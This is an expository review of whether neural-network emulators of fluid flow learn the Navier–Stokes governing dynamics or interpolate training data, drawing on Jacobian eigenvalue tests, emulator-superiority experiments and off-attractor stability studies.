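# Do Neural Emulators of Fluid Flow Learn the Governing Equations or Interpolate Statistical Patterns?

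## The equations of fluid motion and what a neural emulator is trained to do

A neural emulator of fluid flow is a neural network trained on examples of flows to predict or generate the motion of a liquid or gas. Most of the examples come from numerical solvers, programs that compute fluid motion from the Navier–Stokes equations. Solvers are reliable but slower than emulators. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that emulators of the atmosphere now outperform the best physics-based weather models on a wide range of common scores, using orders of magnitude less computation. Researchers disagree about whether the networks have learned the equations, what the training flows look like, or some simpler system that happens to predict well. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of the equations, turbulence and how the networks are trained.

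### The Navier–Stokes equations

For a fluid of constant density the equations read

$$\partial_t v + (v\cdot\nabla)v = -\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2 v + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot v = 0.$$

$v$ is the velocity at each point and time, $\nu$ is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and $p$ and $f$ are the pressure and any outside force, both divided by the density. The equation on the left is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. Its left-hand side is the parcel's acceleration, where $\partial_t v$ is the change of velocity at a fixed point and $(v\cdot\nabla)v$, the advection term, is the change due to the fluid carrying its own velocity along. On the right-hand side, $-\nabla p$ pushes fluid from high pressure to low, $\nu\nabla^2 v$ is friction, which evens out velocity differences between neighbouring parcels, and $f$ stirs the flow. The equation $\nabla\cdot v=0$ makes the fluid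 incompressible, so as much flows into any small volume as flows out of it.

Pressure has no evolution equation of its own. In the lecture notes *Easy Turbulence*, Gawędzki (1999) takes the divergence of the momentum equation and gets $\nabla^2 p = -\nabla\cdot(v\cdot\nabla)v$, so the velocity field at one instant determines the pressure at that instant. The velocity field alone therefore completely describes the flow's present state. Because the pressure at any one point depends on the velocity everywhere in the domain, a network that predicts the next state has to carry information across the whole domain in a single step.

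Smooth flows stay smooth for all time in two dimensions, but not always in three. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a three-dimensional fluid initially at rest, under a smooth force, can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Emulators train on solver output of finite resolution, so the result is more relevant to the limits of the equations than to the emulators' task.

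### Turbulence, chaos and the attractor

The Reynolds number, $Re = L\,\delta v/\nu$, measures the strength of advection relative to friction, where $L$ is the size of the system, $\delta v$ is the typical velocity difference across it, and $\nu$ is the viscosity. When $Re$ is far below 1, the flow is smooth and regular. Between about 1 and 100, its behaviour depends on the set-up, and far above 100 it is turbulent. Gawędzki puts $Re$ at about $10^7$ for a medium-sized river. Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, give $10^6$ for turbomachinery and up to $10^{10}$ for the atmosphere.

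Forces usually stir a flow at large scales, while friction acts mostly at very small ones. In between, large eddies break into smaller and smaller eddies, passing the energy down with little loss. Lewis Fry Richardson described this cascade in 1922. In three dimensions it happens through vortex stretching, in which the flow pulls a vortex lengthwise so that it gets thinner and spins faster. The energy spectrum $E(k)$ gives the kinetic energy at each wavenumber $k$, where a high wavenumber means a small eddy. Between the scales of stirring and friction, three-dimensional turbulence has a spectrum close to $E(k)\propto k^{-5/3}$, as Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory predicts.

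The range of scales widens with the Reynolds number, roughly as $Re^{3/4}$ in each direction, so a three-dimensional simulation that resolves every eddy (a direct numerical simulation, or DNS) needs about $Re^{9/4}$ grid points. At $Re=10^6$ that is about thirty trillion points. This is why people want emulators, and also why nobody has a large training set of fully resolved turbulence at the Reynolds numbers of aircraft or weather.

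Many tests therefore use two-dimensional flows, often Kolmogorov flow, in which a sinusoidal force drives fluid in a periodic box. Vortex stretching cannot occur in two dimensions, and in the usual set-up the energy spectrum falls very steeply, about as $k^{-5}$, which makes the flow much easier to emulate. If a $k^{-5/3}$ spectrum continued indefinitely, about a fifth of its energy would be in eddies more than ten times smaller than the largest, compared with one part in ten thousand for $k^{-5}$. Biferale and Buzzicotti place Kolmogorov flow at the smoothest and least demanding end of the two-dimensional test cases, so success on it is little evidence of how an emulator would handle three-dimensional turbulence.

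Turbulent flows and Kolmogorov flow are chaotic, so a small difference $\delta_0$ between two states grows to about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only $\ln(1000)/\lambda\approx 6.9/\lambda$. In a flow with many scales the gain can be even smaller, because small errors grow faster than large ones (the butterfly effect). Neither an emulator nor a solver can follow one particular turbulent trajectory for long, so past a certain point only the statistics are comparable.

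A flow under steady stirring and friction also loses the traces of its initial state. It settles into a limited set of states, called its attractor, and keeps moving among them indefinitely. People who build training sets often discard the early part of each simulation so that the data lie on the attractor. The training data then show what happens next only from states on the attractor, while the equations determine what happens next from every possible state. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

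### From a solver to an emulator

A solver replaces the continuous fields with numbers on a grid, and derivatives with arithmetic on those numbers. For instance, the second derivative of $u$ at grid point $i$ becomes $(u_{i-1}-2u_i+u_{i+1})/\Delta x^2$. The equations then give a rate of change for every number on the grid, and the simplest solver multiplies each rate by a small time step and adds the result to the current value. If $P$ denotes one such update, then $u^{n+1}=P(u^n)$. Applying $P$ repeatedly approximates the flow map, the function that takes the state of a flow to its state a fixed interval later.

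An emulator $f_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, trains to do the same job in one pass. The trainer runs the solver, stores its states at regular intervals (usually much longer than the solver's own time step) and adjusts the weights to make the one-step loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(u^n)-u^{n+1}\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where the average runs over pairs of consecutive stored states. Neither viscosity nor pressure appears in this formula. The equations reach the network only through the examples, unless the trainer adds a penalty for violating them, which is physics-informed training. The squared error also has a bias built in. Since it adds up differences in proportion to their energy, it responds mostly to the large eddies that hold most of the energy, and a network that blurs the small ones pays almost nothing for it.

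To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the emulator its own output, again and again. This is a rollout. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, write the rollout error as a sum of two parts. With $F$ for the true one-step map, $u_k$ for the true state and $\hat u_k$ for the emulator's,

$$\hat u_{k+1}-u_{k+1} = \big[f_\theta(\hat u_k)-F(\hat u_k)\big]+\big[F(\hat u_k)-F(u_k)\big].$$

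The first bracket is the new error the network makes from its current predicted state. The second is the error from earlier steps, carried forward by the true dynamics. Because the two can partly cancel, a low rollout error does not guarantee that the individual steps are accurate. Accumulated error can also push the predicted state away from anything in the training set. Trainers can partially address this by adding a little noise to the inputs or by using rollout training, in which the loss covers several consecutive steps, so the network has to correct for its own compounding errors. Wang, Chen and Thuerey (2026) favour rollout training in *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity*.

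The networks come in a few common designs. A U-Net applies small learned filters on a series of coarser and coarser grids, then works back up to the fine one. After the resolution has been halved four times, a filter three points wide reaches sixteen of the original grid points in each direction. A Fourier neural operator (FNO) breaks the field into waves, multiplies their amplitudes by learned numbers and reassembles the field, usually keeping only the dozen or two longest waves. A transformer cuts the field into patches and combines every patch with every other, using weights that depend on the patches' contents. All of these designs move information over long distances, which is needed to compute the pressure.

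They also resemble numerical solvers. Köhler's doctoral thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), points out that a single filter three points wide, with no nonlinearity after it, is exactly a finite-difference formula with learned coefficients. He draws similar parallels between FNOs and spectral solvers, which compute derivatives by multiplying wave amplitudes, and between U-Nets and multigrid methods, which correct errors on a hierarchy of grids. Transformers have the least physics in their design. The resemblance means that such networks can represent something like a solver, but not that training will produce one.

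Most emulators handle one equation with one viscosity on one grid. Since about 2023, several groups have trained larger models on many partial differential equations (PDEs) at once, hoping that what the models learn about shared ingredients such as advection and diffusion will transfer from one system to the next. MPP, short for Multiple Physics Pretraining, predicts the next state across several physical systems. DPOT does the same from inputs with added noise, and Poseidon trains on a varied set of two-dimensional flows. Walrus, which Michael McCabe and colleagues published in 2026, covers fluids and other continuous media. The model in *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (De Carvalho and Malossi, 2025) had the best accuracy on six of twelve datasets from The Well, a public collection of simulations. *UniFluids* (2026) reports that most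 of these models are still deterministic next-step predictors whose errors compound. Users then retrain them briefly on data from the flow they care about. When those data are few or noisy, the model may produce "statistically likely but physically incorrect" results, according to *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026).

Generative emulators instead learn a probability distribution and draw samples from it. In a diffusion model, currently the most common type, the trainer adds increasing amounts of random noise to stored flow states, and the network learns which way to move a noisy field to make it more like the data. To generate a flow, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it in the learned direction. Some generative emulators learn the distribution of single snapshots, $p(u)$. These don't model change over time, so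 they make no predictions about dynamics, although the equations do affect the snapshots, for instance in the flux of energy between scales. Others learn the distribution of the next state given the present one, $p(u^{n+1}\mid u^n)$, and roll out like any other emulator. If the flow is deterministic and the network sees all of it, only one next state is possible, so in principle learning a distribution adds nothing. Biferale and Buzzicotti accordingly see the strongest case for generative models when part of the flow is missing from the input, so that several continuations are possible.

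### Four meanings of "it has learned the equations"

Some of the disagreement about emulators arises because researchers test for one property and draw conclusions about another. The claim that a network has learned the equations can mean at least four things, ordered from level 1, the easiest to satisfy, to level 4, the hardest.

Level 1 tests one-time statistics, meaning whether the emulator's individual states have the same mean, variance, energy spectrum and frequency of intense vortices as the real flow. These statistics do not depend on the order of the states, so a simulation with its frames randomly shuffled would pass every Level 1 test despite having no dynamics. Matching the energy spectrum alone is a weaker test, because suitably filtered random noise can have the right spectrum without any recognisable eddies. An emulator that succeeds only at this level has learned the flow's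 *statistical texture*.

At level 2, the emulator correctly predicts the next state for flows like those in training, meaning new states from the same attractor with the same viscosity and forcing. Standard test scores measure this. The shuffled film fails at this level, but interpolation might succeed, because a network that blended the successors of the closest training states could predict well wherever the training states lay close enough together.

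At level 3, an emulator responds correctly to perturbed states outside the training set. To test this, the experimenter deliberately alters a state, runs a solver and the emulator from it, and compares the results. Li and colleagues, for example, trained only on undisturbed trajectories of Kolmogorov flow, then tested with 256 perturbed versions of each starting state, each with its own DNS. For very small perturbations, the response is given by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. Wang and colleagues computed it from the trained network by automatic differentiation. A long rollout also carries an emulator into unfamiliar states, but by accident, and Köhler complains that people often confuse the two kinds of test.

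Level 4 requires predictions that change with viscosity, forcing, domain size and scale as the equations dictate. Part of this requirement is exact and can be checked without a solver. Gawędzki gives the rule that if $v(t,x)$ solves the equations with viscosity $\nu$ and force $f(t,x)$, then for any positive numbers $\tau$ and $s$ the flow $\tau s^{-1}v(\tau t, s x)$ solves them with viscosity $\tau s^{-2}\nu$ and force $\tau^2 s^{-1} f(\tau t, s x)$. For example, with $s=1$ and $\tau=2$, doubling the viscosity and making the force four times as strong and twice as fast must give the same flow at double speed. An emulator that gives anything else has missed something the equations contain. Changes that alter the Reynolds number are harder, since the attractor changes and a solver has to supply the right answer.

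An ordinary emulator cannot attempt level 4, because its weights encode a single viscosity and its input does not indicate a different one. The trainer has to supply the viscosity. In *TURTLES*, a benchmark of three-dimensional wakes behind cylinders, Platenburg, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues (2026) give their networks the Reynolds number alongside the flow. *Conditioning on PDE Parameters to Generalise Deep Learning Emulation* (2025) similarly supplies a parameter that shapes zonal jets, and tests at values absent from training.

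The levels are ordered by difficulty, but success at one does not strictly imply success at those below. Platenburg and colleagues find that some emulators trained to predict the next state still lose small-scale energy over a rollout, which makes their long-run statistics wrong. All four levels concern behaviour, so none requires the Navier–Stokes formula to be written in the weights. That seems a fair standard, since a solver doesn't contain the continuous equations either. It contains a recipe such as the three-point difference above, and two solvers for the same flow can use quite different recipes.

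There are three main views of how far up this scale emulators get, and why. The first is that an emulator trained on sufficiently varied data approximates the solver's step, and therefore also works for states that were not in that data. The second is that it interpolates between training examples and loses accuracy outside the range they cover. The most recent view, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues put forward for weather models, is that an emulator learns a dynamical system of its own, which is more predictable than the real flow because coarse-graining has removed small and fast motions from the training data.

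## The case that emulators learn the governing dynamics

For a given fluid, forcing and time step, every pair of successive states in a training set is a sample of a single function, the flow map. A network with a very small one-step loss on many varied pairs closely matches the flow map at those pairs, and if they lie close enough together, it can differ only slightly from the flow map between them. The equation can be recovered from the flow map, because the change from one state to the next, divided by the time step, approaches the equation's right-hand side as the step shrinks. So a network that has learned the flow map has learned what the equation implies at that time step.

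The obvious weak point is the condition "close enough together". A flow on a 256 by 256 grid has tens of thousands of variables, and no training set fills a space that large. The best answer is that much of the rule is local. Over a short step, the change in velocity at a point due to advection and friction depends only on the nearby fluid. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every point, so each grid point of each snapshot is another example of the same rule, and even one trajectory contains many examples.

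Results from APEBench, a benchmark of 46 equation set-ups that Köhler built for his thesis, fit the view that emulators learn the governing dynamics. Local convolutional networks gained little from more data after as few as five training trajectories, while FNOs needed more. The local networks also failed when the flow crossed more grid cells in one step than their filters could reach, much as a finite-difference solver fails when its formula doesn't extend as far as the fluid travels. The argument from locality is weaker for incompressible flow than for simpler equations, because pressure depends on the whole domain at once.

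### The link between the emulator's Jacobian and the equation

An emulator's response to a small disturbance is a stricter test than its one-step accuracy, because a curve can pass close to every data point and still have the wrong slope at each of them. Wang and colleagues based their study on this test.

Write the equation on a grid as $\dot q = g(q)$, where $q$ lists all the numbers that describe the flow. Take a base state $q_b$ that solves the equation, add a small disturbance $q'$, and keep only terms of first order in $q'$. The disturbance then obeys

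$$\dot q' = A\,q', \qquad A=\frac{\partial g}{\partial q}\Big|_{q_b}.$$

If the base state is steady, $A$ is constant, and after a time $\Delta t$ the disturbance has become $\exp(A\Delta t)\,q'$. The same expansion applied to the emulator, $q_{n+1}=f_\theta(q_n)$, gives $q'_{n+1}=N q'_n$, where $N=\partial f_\theta/\partial q$ is the emulator's Jacobian. An emulator that equals the flow map must treat every small disturbance as the equation does, so

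$$N=\exp(A\,\Delta t).$$

$N$ and $A$ then have the same eigenvectors, the patterns that grow, shrink or oscillate without changing shape. Each eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $A$ corresponds to an eigenvalue $\mu=e^{\sigma\Delta t}$ of $N$. The real part of $\sigma$ is the pattern's growth rate and the imaginary part is its frequency, so a pattern grows when $|\mu|>1$ and decays when $|\mu|<1$.

Computing $N$ doesn't require knowing the equation, because automatic differentiation, which also supplies the gradients for training, gives $N$ at any input. For a flow that repeats itself, Wang and colleagues multiply the Jacobians at successive points around one cycle to determine whether a disturbance to the cycle grows or fades. To reduce noise, they average the Jacobians of several networks trained from different random starting weights.

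### Jacobians of emulators trained only on data

Their simplest case is a three-variable model of the wake behind a cylinder:

$$\dot x = 0.1x-y-0.1xz,\qquad \dot y = x+0.1y-0.1yz,\qquad \dot z=-10\,(z-x^2-y^2).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ describe the alternating vortices that the cylinder sheds, and $z$ is the change they make to the average flow. Wang and colleagues trained a network with ten neurons per hidden layer on 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps, with $\Delta t = 0.05$. At the origin, where there are no vortices, the eigenvalues of $N$ are $1.0038\pm0.0502i$ and 0.6065 under the exact equations, and were $1.0038\pm0.0502i$ and 0.6059 for the network. Converting the network's eigenvalues with $\sigma=\ln\mu/\Delta t$ gives a growth rate of 0.10, a frequency of 1.00 and a decay rate of 10.02. The corresponding coefficients in the equations are 0.1, 1 and 10. The network also matched the equations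 away from the origin, where the vortices settle into a regular cycle. After one cycle, a disturbance to the vortices' strength shrinks to 27.7% of its initial size under the equations and to 27.6% under the network.

The agreement is about as close as possible, but the test is easy. A hundred thousand samples cover a three-variable space so densely that any smooth interpolation between them would also have nearly the right slopes.

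The second system is the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, a one-dimensional stand-in for flows such as wakes and jets, in which disturbances grow as the flow carries them downstream. The data were only 30 simulations of 100 snapshots, on 220 grid points. Wang and colleagues used a linear version and a nonlinear one, in which an extra cubic term stops the growth. They compared the network with dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a standard method that fits one matrix to all the pairs of successive snapshots. On the linear data both methods recovered the leading eigenvalues. On the nonlinear data DMD produced several growing patterns where the equation has exactly one, whereas the network still found that pattern and its growth rate. The network had separated how small disturbances behave from how large ones saturate, which fitting an average trend to the data cannot do. However, the network's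 weaker eigenvalues were noisy, and its predicted response to outside forcing was accurate only near the frequency where the response peaks.

The third system is the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, for flow in a three-dimensional channel at $Re=2000$. The training data were 60 simulations of large disturbances to the smooth flow. One velocity field contains nearly 200,000 numbers, so Wang and colleagues first used proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) to reduce each field to the strengths of the 100 patterns that hold the most energy in the data. For small disturbances to this flow, theory gives eigenvalues on three branches, one for motion near the walls, one for the centre of the channel, and one for patterns that friction damps very quickly. The network recovered the leading wall and centre eigenvalues but missed the heavily damped branch. It also produced spurious patterns that do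 not oscillate. The researchers traced these to subtracting the smooth flow and rescaling the remainder when they prepared the data, which distorts strongly nonlinear data. In a two-dimensional version, the spurious patterns disappeared when the initial disturbances were $10^{-6}$ in size instead of $10^{-1}$. The network still correctly predicted that the channel responds most strongly to forcing at a frequency of 0.38 in the study's units, but it also produced a false second peak at zero.

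A further test, on a two-dimensional cylinder wake at $Re=100$, is harder to explain as memorisation of the dominant pattern. The fully developed wake sheds vortices at a frequency of 0.166, but according to the linearised equations, the first small disturbances to the steady flow oscillate at 0.12. The network's Jacobian at the steady flow also gave 0.12. However, the simulations had started close to the steady flow, so the training set included this early stage.

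The fourth main system is the observed tropical Pacific from 1958 to 2017, recorded in 720 monthly maps of sea-surface temperature and sea-surface height, reduced to 14 numbers each. The network's leading pattern was El Niño, with a period of about three years and a fading time of 15 months. The fading time is 19 months in a linear statistical model that varies with the seasons and 11 months in one that doesn't. Between December and June the network's pattern lost nearly half its strength, against 16% in the seasonal model. Wang and colleagues leave open which is closer to the real ocean. No exact Jacobian exists to settle the question, so this case shows that two ways of fitting data roughly agree but has little bearing on whether the network learned the governing equations. Tests of atmospheric emulators against known physics have come from idealised experiments instead.

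Because the monthly Pacific maps contain noise and omit most of the ocean, the same present state can lead to different next states, and a network trained on squared error learns to predict their average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when the data omit part of a system, the Jacobian describes only the rest, and its eigenvalues may not match those of the full system.

### Where the argument runs out

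Even a perfect step map does not determine the equation uniquely. Adding $2\pi i/\Delta t$ to an eigenvalue $\sigma$ leaves $e^{\sigma\Delta t}$ unchanged, because the pattern makes one extra full turn between snapshots. In the three-variable wake model, $2\pi/\Delta t$ is about 125.7, so a wake with frequency 126.7 produces exactly the same snapshots as one with frequency 1, and training on those snapshots cannot distinguish the two equations. In matrix terms, $N=\exp(A\Delta t)$ has many solutions $A$. It can also have no real solution, for example when $N$ has a single negative eigenvalue, so an imperfect emulator may correspond to no equation of this kind.

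The ambiguity doesn't affect stability, since $|\mu|$ fixes the growth rate. It matters when someone needs $A$ itself, for example to compute how the flow responds to steady forcing at some frequency. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against taking the logarithm of the whole matrix. They keep only the leading eigenvalues and their patterns, and calculate in that smaller space. This avoids the worst of the problem, but each remaining eigenvalue still has many logarithms. Choosing the one with the slowest oscillation is correct only if there are at least two snapshots per cycle. The wake model has about 126 per cycle, but an emulator with a long time step may have too few for its fastest motions. As a possible extension, Wang and colleagues suggest training on unevenly spaced snapshots, which would help because two equations that agree at one interval usually disagree at another.

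A separate difficulty is that the patterns friction damps fastest are the hardest to recover from a step map. Since $\sigma=\ln\mu/\Delta t$, an error $\delta$ in $\mu$ becomes an error of about $\delta/(\mu\Delta t)$ in $\sigma$, which is large when $\mu$ is close to zero. These patterns also leave the weakest traces in the data. Wang and colleagues found this difficulty in both the channel and the Ginzburg–Landau equation, and reply that such patterns contribute almost nothing to the long-term behaviour of a disturbance. This is a good reply when the question is whether a smooth flow is stable, but it is less convincing for turbulence, because the flow loses its energy in small, strongly damped eddies.

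Applying POD before training helped with the weaker patterns. In the two-dimensional channel, a U-Net trained on the full velocity fields found only the leading wall and centre patterns, and most of its other eigenvalues were spurious. The three-dimensional network trained on 100 POD amplitudes also placed the eigenvalues of several weaker patterns on the correct branches. The researchers attribute this to the network no longer having to discover the patterns, only to learn how their strengths change. The reduced network is a better tool, but the researchers had already extracted the patterns for it with POD.

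The strongest evidence against this view comes from the same study. The Lorenz system has three variables and seven terms, and its chaotic attractor has two lobes. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on trajectories throughout the attractor, its Jacobians were nearly exact. At the origin, for instance, the largest eigenvalue was 1.1253, and the correct value was 1.1256. They then trained new networks on the same number of samples from only one lobe. The Jacobians were accurate on that lobe but got steadily worse towards the other. The same seven terms govern both lobes, which are mirror images, so a network that had found the equations would have done equally well on both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method works within well-covered regimes and should not be expected to work in different ones.

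Their other training sets cover a wide range of flow states, because the trajectories start from varied initial conditions and the channel snapshots come from the period when disturbances are still evolving. Training sets restricted to the attractor cover a much narrower range, so the good Jacobians may not carry over to emulators trained on them.

None of the systems is fully turbulent either. The study compares the network with the equations around smooth channel flow at $Re=2000$, which is stable to small disturbances. A Jacobian for the full three-dimensional field would have about $4\times10^{10}$ entries, so the study reduces the field to 100 patterns. Wang and colleagues argue that this reduction keeps the patterns that dominate the dynamics because they usually dominate the energy as well. In turbulence many more patterns matter at once, and nobody has shown that a network recovers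 them as reliably.

### Emulators that beat the solver that trained them

If a network only copied its training data, it could not be more accurate than the solver that produced them. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, showed that it sometimes is. (Koehler is the Köhler of the thesis, and Thuerey also co-wrote the Jacobian study, so both lines of evidence come from one group in Munich.) They train an emulator on the output of a crude solver, then compare both with a much more accurate reference. Their superiority ratio is

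$$\xi=\frac{\text{emulator's error against the reference}}{\text{crude solver's error against the reference}},$$

and the emulator is superior when $\xi<1$.

The simplest example needs only one trainable number. Take the diffusion equation $\partial_t u=\nu\,\partial_{xx}u$ on a periodic line of length 1 with $N$ grid points (here $N$ is a count, not the Jacobian). Diffusion shrinks each wave without changing its shape, so a method amounts to a rule for how much of the wave's amplitude remains after one step. For a wave with $m$ cycles along the line, let $\phi=m/N$, and let $\gamma=2\nu N^2\Delta t$ measure the strength of the diffusion. The exact fraction is $e^{-\gamma(2\pi\phi)^2/2}$. The crude solver is implicit, meaning that it evaluates the diffusion term at the end of the step, and it leaves

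$$\frac{1}{1+2\gamma\sin^2(\pi\phi)}.$$

The emulator is a three-point formula of the explicit kind, which evaluates the diffusion term at the start of the step. It leaves $1-2\theta\sin^2(\pi\phi)$, and $\theta$ is the number to be learned. Training it on the implicit solver's output for a single wave, with $\phi=\psi$, means making the two expressions equal there, so

$$\theta=\frac{\gamma}{1+2\gamma\sin^2(\pi\psi)}.$$

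In Köhler's worked case, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\psi=0.15$, which gives $\theta\approx0.415$. The table lists the fraction of amplitude left after one step. The last column uses the emulator's formula without training, with $\theta$ set to the correct value, $\theta=\gamma=0.5$.

| Grid points per wave | Exact | Crude solver | Trained emulator | Same formula, $\theta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.976 |
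| 6.7 (training wave) | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.794 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.171 | 0.000 |

On the training wave, the emulator reproduces the solver's error exactly. On shorter waves, which it never trained on, it is much more accurate than the solver, with $\xi\approx0.36$ at four points per wave. An emulator that only copied the solver would have matched its error at every wavelength. On waves longer than the training wave, however, the emulator is less accurate than the solver.

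The last column shows that the emulator's advantage comes from the physics built into its form, not from the training data. The three-point formula was already a good approximation to diffusion, and with the correct $\theta$ it does at least as well as the trained emulator in every row. Training on crude data pulled $\theta$ down to 0.415, equivalent to a viscosity 17% too low. If the training solver is itself the explicit formula, training recovers $\theta=\gamma$ exactly, so the emulator copies the solver and has no advantage over it. Köhler concludes that superiority requires a solver whose errors differ in structure from the emulator's built-in tendencies, a test that differs from the training conditions, and a solver crude enough to leave room for improvement.

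Full neural networks can also be more accurate than the solver that produced their training data. Koehler and Thuerey trained several designs on the advection equation, in which a pattern moves at constant speed, using data from a solver that blurs the pattern as it moves. On test waves like those in training, nearly every design was less accurate than the solver at the first step but overtook it later in the rollout, because its errors built up more slowly. On richer waves than those in training, only a plain convolutional network with local filters was more accurate than the solver, unlike FNOs and transformers, whose layers span the whole domain. Advection is a local process, so the design that generalised was the one whose built-in bias matches the equation.

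Koehler and Thuerey's most striking case is the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional relative of Navier–Stokes in which smooth waves steepen into shocks. The crude solver stops its calculation of the nonlinear term early, so its shocks move at the wrong speed. Koehler and Thuerey trained a U-Net on only the first two snapshots of each run, before any shock had formed. When the network was run forward step by step, it produced shocks that moved at nearly the correct speed, and for a number of steps it was more accurate than the solver. It can't have memorised shocks, because the training set had none. However, the solver's errors are small while the wave is still smooth, so the network trained on nearly correct examples. That doesn't explain how it generalised from smooth waves to shocks, and Koehler and Thuerey offer only the hypothesis that its convolutional design carries what it learned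 on long waves over to short ones.

Other evidence from the same group points the other way. Wang and colleagues warn that emulators may struggle with shocks unless the training data contain enough of them, and Köhler's benchmark found that short training runs hurt most for equations that pass through several stages, such as Burgers. Koehler and Thuerey also cite a 2024 study in which Arvind Mohan and colleagues found that networks can learn the numerical errors in their training data. Superiority is therefore possible but shouldn't be expected by default, and it has a limit. The emulators in Köhler's experiments typically had errors of around 1%, and 0.1% at best, while a solver can reduce its numerical error almost indefinitely with a finer grid and smaller steps. Köhler notes that larger networks should in theory get past this limit but haven't in practice, probably because of how networks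 are trained and how errors feed back during a rollout.

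## The case that emulators interpolate between training examples

The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on one lobe of the Lorenz attractor performed steadily worse towards the other lobe, although the same equations govern both. People who think emulators interpolate between training examples would expect this.

1. Training adjusts a network only through its errors on states in the training set.
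2. Those states lie on or near the attractor.
3. Many different maps agree on those states and disagree elsewhere.
4. These maps all have the same loss, so the loss gives training no reason to end at the one that solves the equation.

If all four hold, an emulator's architecture, random starting weights and training algorithm determine what it does away from the attractor, and the data do not. The emulator might still be right there, but a low error on ordinary test data would not be evidence of that. One reply is that a network's design can favour the right map even though the loss doesn't, as local filters did in Koehler and Thuerey's experiments.

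### Different rules that fit the same data

The heat equation, another name for the diffusion equation in Köhler's example, shows the problem with simple arithmetic. On a periodic line of length $2\pi$, with $\nu=0.01$ and a time step $\Delta t=1$, a wave with $k$ cycles along the line keeps the fraction $e^{-\nu k^2\Delta t}$ of its amplitude each step. Suppose the training fields contain only waves with $k$ from 1 to 4.

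The table compares the exact fraction with two other rules. Rule A, $1-\nu k^2\Delta t$, is what the simplest explicit solver would use. Rule B is the exact fraction plus $10^{-7}(k^2-1)(k^2-4)(k^2-9)(k^2-16)$, a term that is zero for every wave in the training set.

| Wavenumber $k$ | Exact | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 4 (in training) | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
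| 6 | 0.698 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 8 | 0.527 | 0.360 | 1.525 |

If the four training waves are equally strong, Rule A's typical error on them is about 0.6%, lower than that of most of Köhler's emulators, so an emulator that had learned Rule A would look very accurate. But at $k=8$, Rule A removes 64% of the wave instead of the correct 47%, and from $k=15$ upwards it makes waves grow.

Rule B makes the wave at $k=8$ grow by 50% at every step, which diffusion never does. But Rule B has zero training error, so its loss is lower than Rule A's. Replacing $10^{-7}$ with any other number gives another rule with zero training error. A lookup table with one entry for each $k$ up to 4 also fits the training data perfectly, but it has no entry for $k=8$.

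An FNO is partly such a table, because it has separate learned multipliers for each wave it keeps. Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, trained FNOs on a one-dimensional wave equation with smooth starting fields. When they tested the networks on fields that also contained shorter waves, the error rose sharply. Raising the number of waves the network kept from 8 to 16 to 32 increased this error further, while accuracy on familiar fields hardly changed. Xie and Luo argue that this happened because the training data did not constrain the extra multipliers. By contrast, a three-point filter applies the same few numbers to every wave, so fitting the long waves also fixes its response to the short ones.

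Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved a general result about systems with more than one attractor. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. If the data come from only some basins and the model can represent any smooth system, infinitely many models fit the observed basins perfectly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. They also proved nearly the opposite for a method that assumes more about the system by building its equation from a fixed list of terms. If the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory is usually enough to identify the system everywhere.

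The result leaves open whether training tends to find the right model anyway. Göring and colleagues tested this on an oscillator with two stable resting positions, each with its own basin, the set of starting states that settle there. Networks trained on one basin failed on the other, however much data they had. The same architectures learned both basins when trained on data from both, so they could represent the whole system. The researchers then took networks that already reproduced both basins and kept training them on only one. This moved the networks away from the right model, raising the error on the other basin about twentyfold while the error on the first stayed much the same.

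This is strong evidence that ordinary training doesn't favour the true system, but the systems are small, and the theorem doesn't apply to a flow with a single attractor. Göring and colleagues note that current methods do well on single-attractor systems when the goal is to reproduce behaviour on the attractor. A direct test is needed to determine whether a fluid emulator handles states off the attractor.

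### What a turbulence emulator does off the attractor

Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, ran that test on three-dimensional turbulence. They trained a U-Net on a direct numerical simulation with $128^3$ grid points, where each step covers a twentieth of the time a large eddy takes to turn over. They then added tiny perturbations to flow states and measured how much one step enlarged or shrank them in both the simulation and the network.

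Random small-scale noise shrank to 42% of its original size in the simulation, because friction removes it quickly, but grew slightly in the U-Net, to 104%. The simulation multiplied a perturbation by 1.036 in the most unstable direction the researchers found, while the U-Net multiplied one by 2.86 in its own most unstable direction. The two directions were almost completely unrelated. The flow's own chaos is much too slow to explain the network's instability, which comes from directions in which the training data had no examples.

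The U-Net's rollouts typically failed after 21 steps, about one turnover of a large eddy. Dai and colleagues then selected a few hundred states off the attractor, taken from the network's own rollouts, from a search for inputs that made its predictions go wrong, and from perturbed training states. They ran the DNS from each state and trained the network further on the results. The median time to failure rose to 721 steps, compared with 47 when they added the same amount of new data from ordinary simulations.

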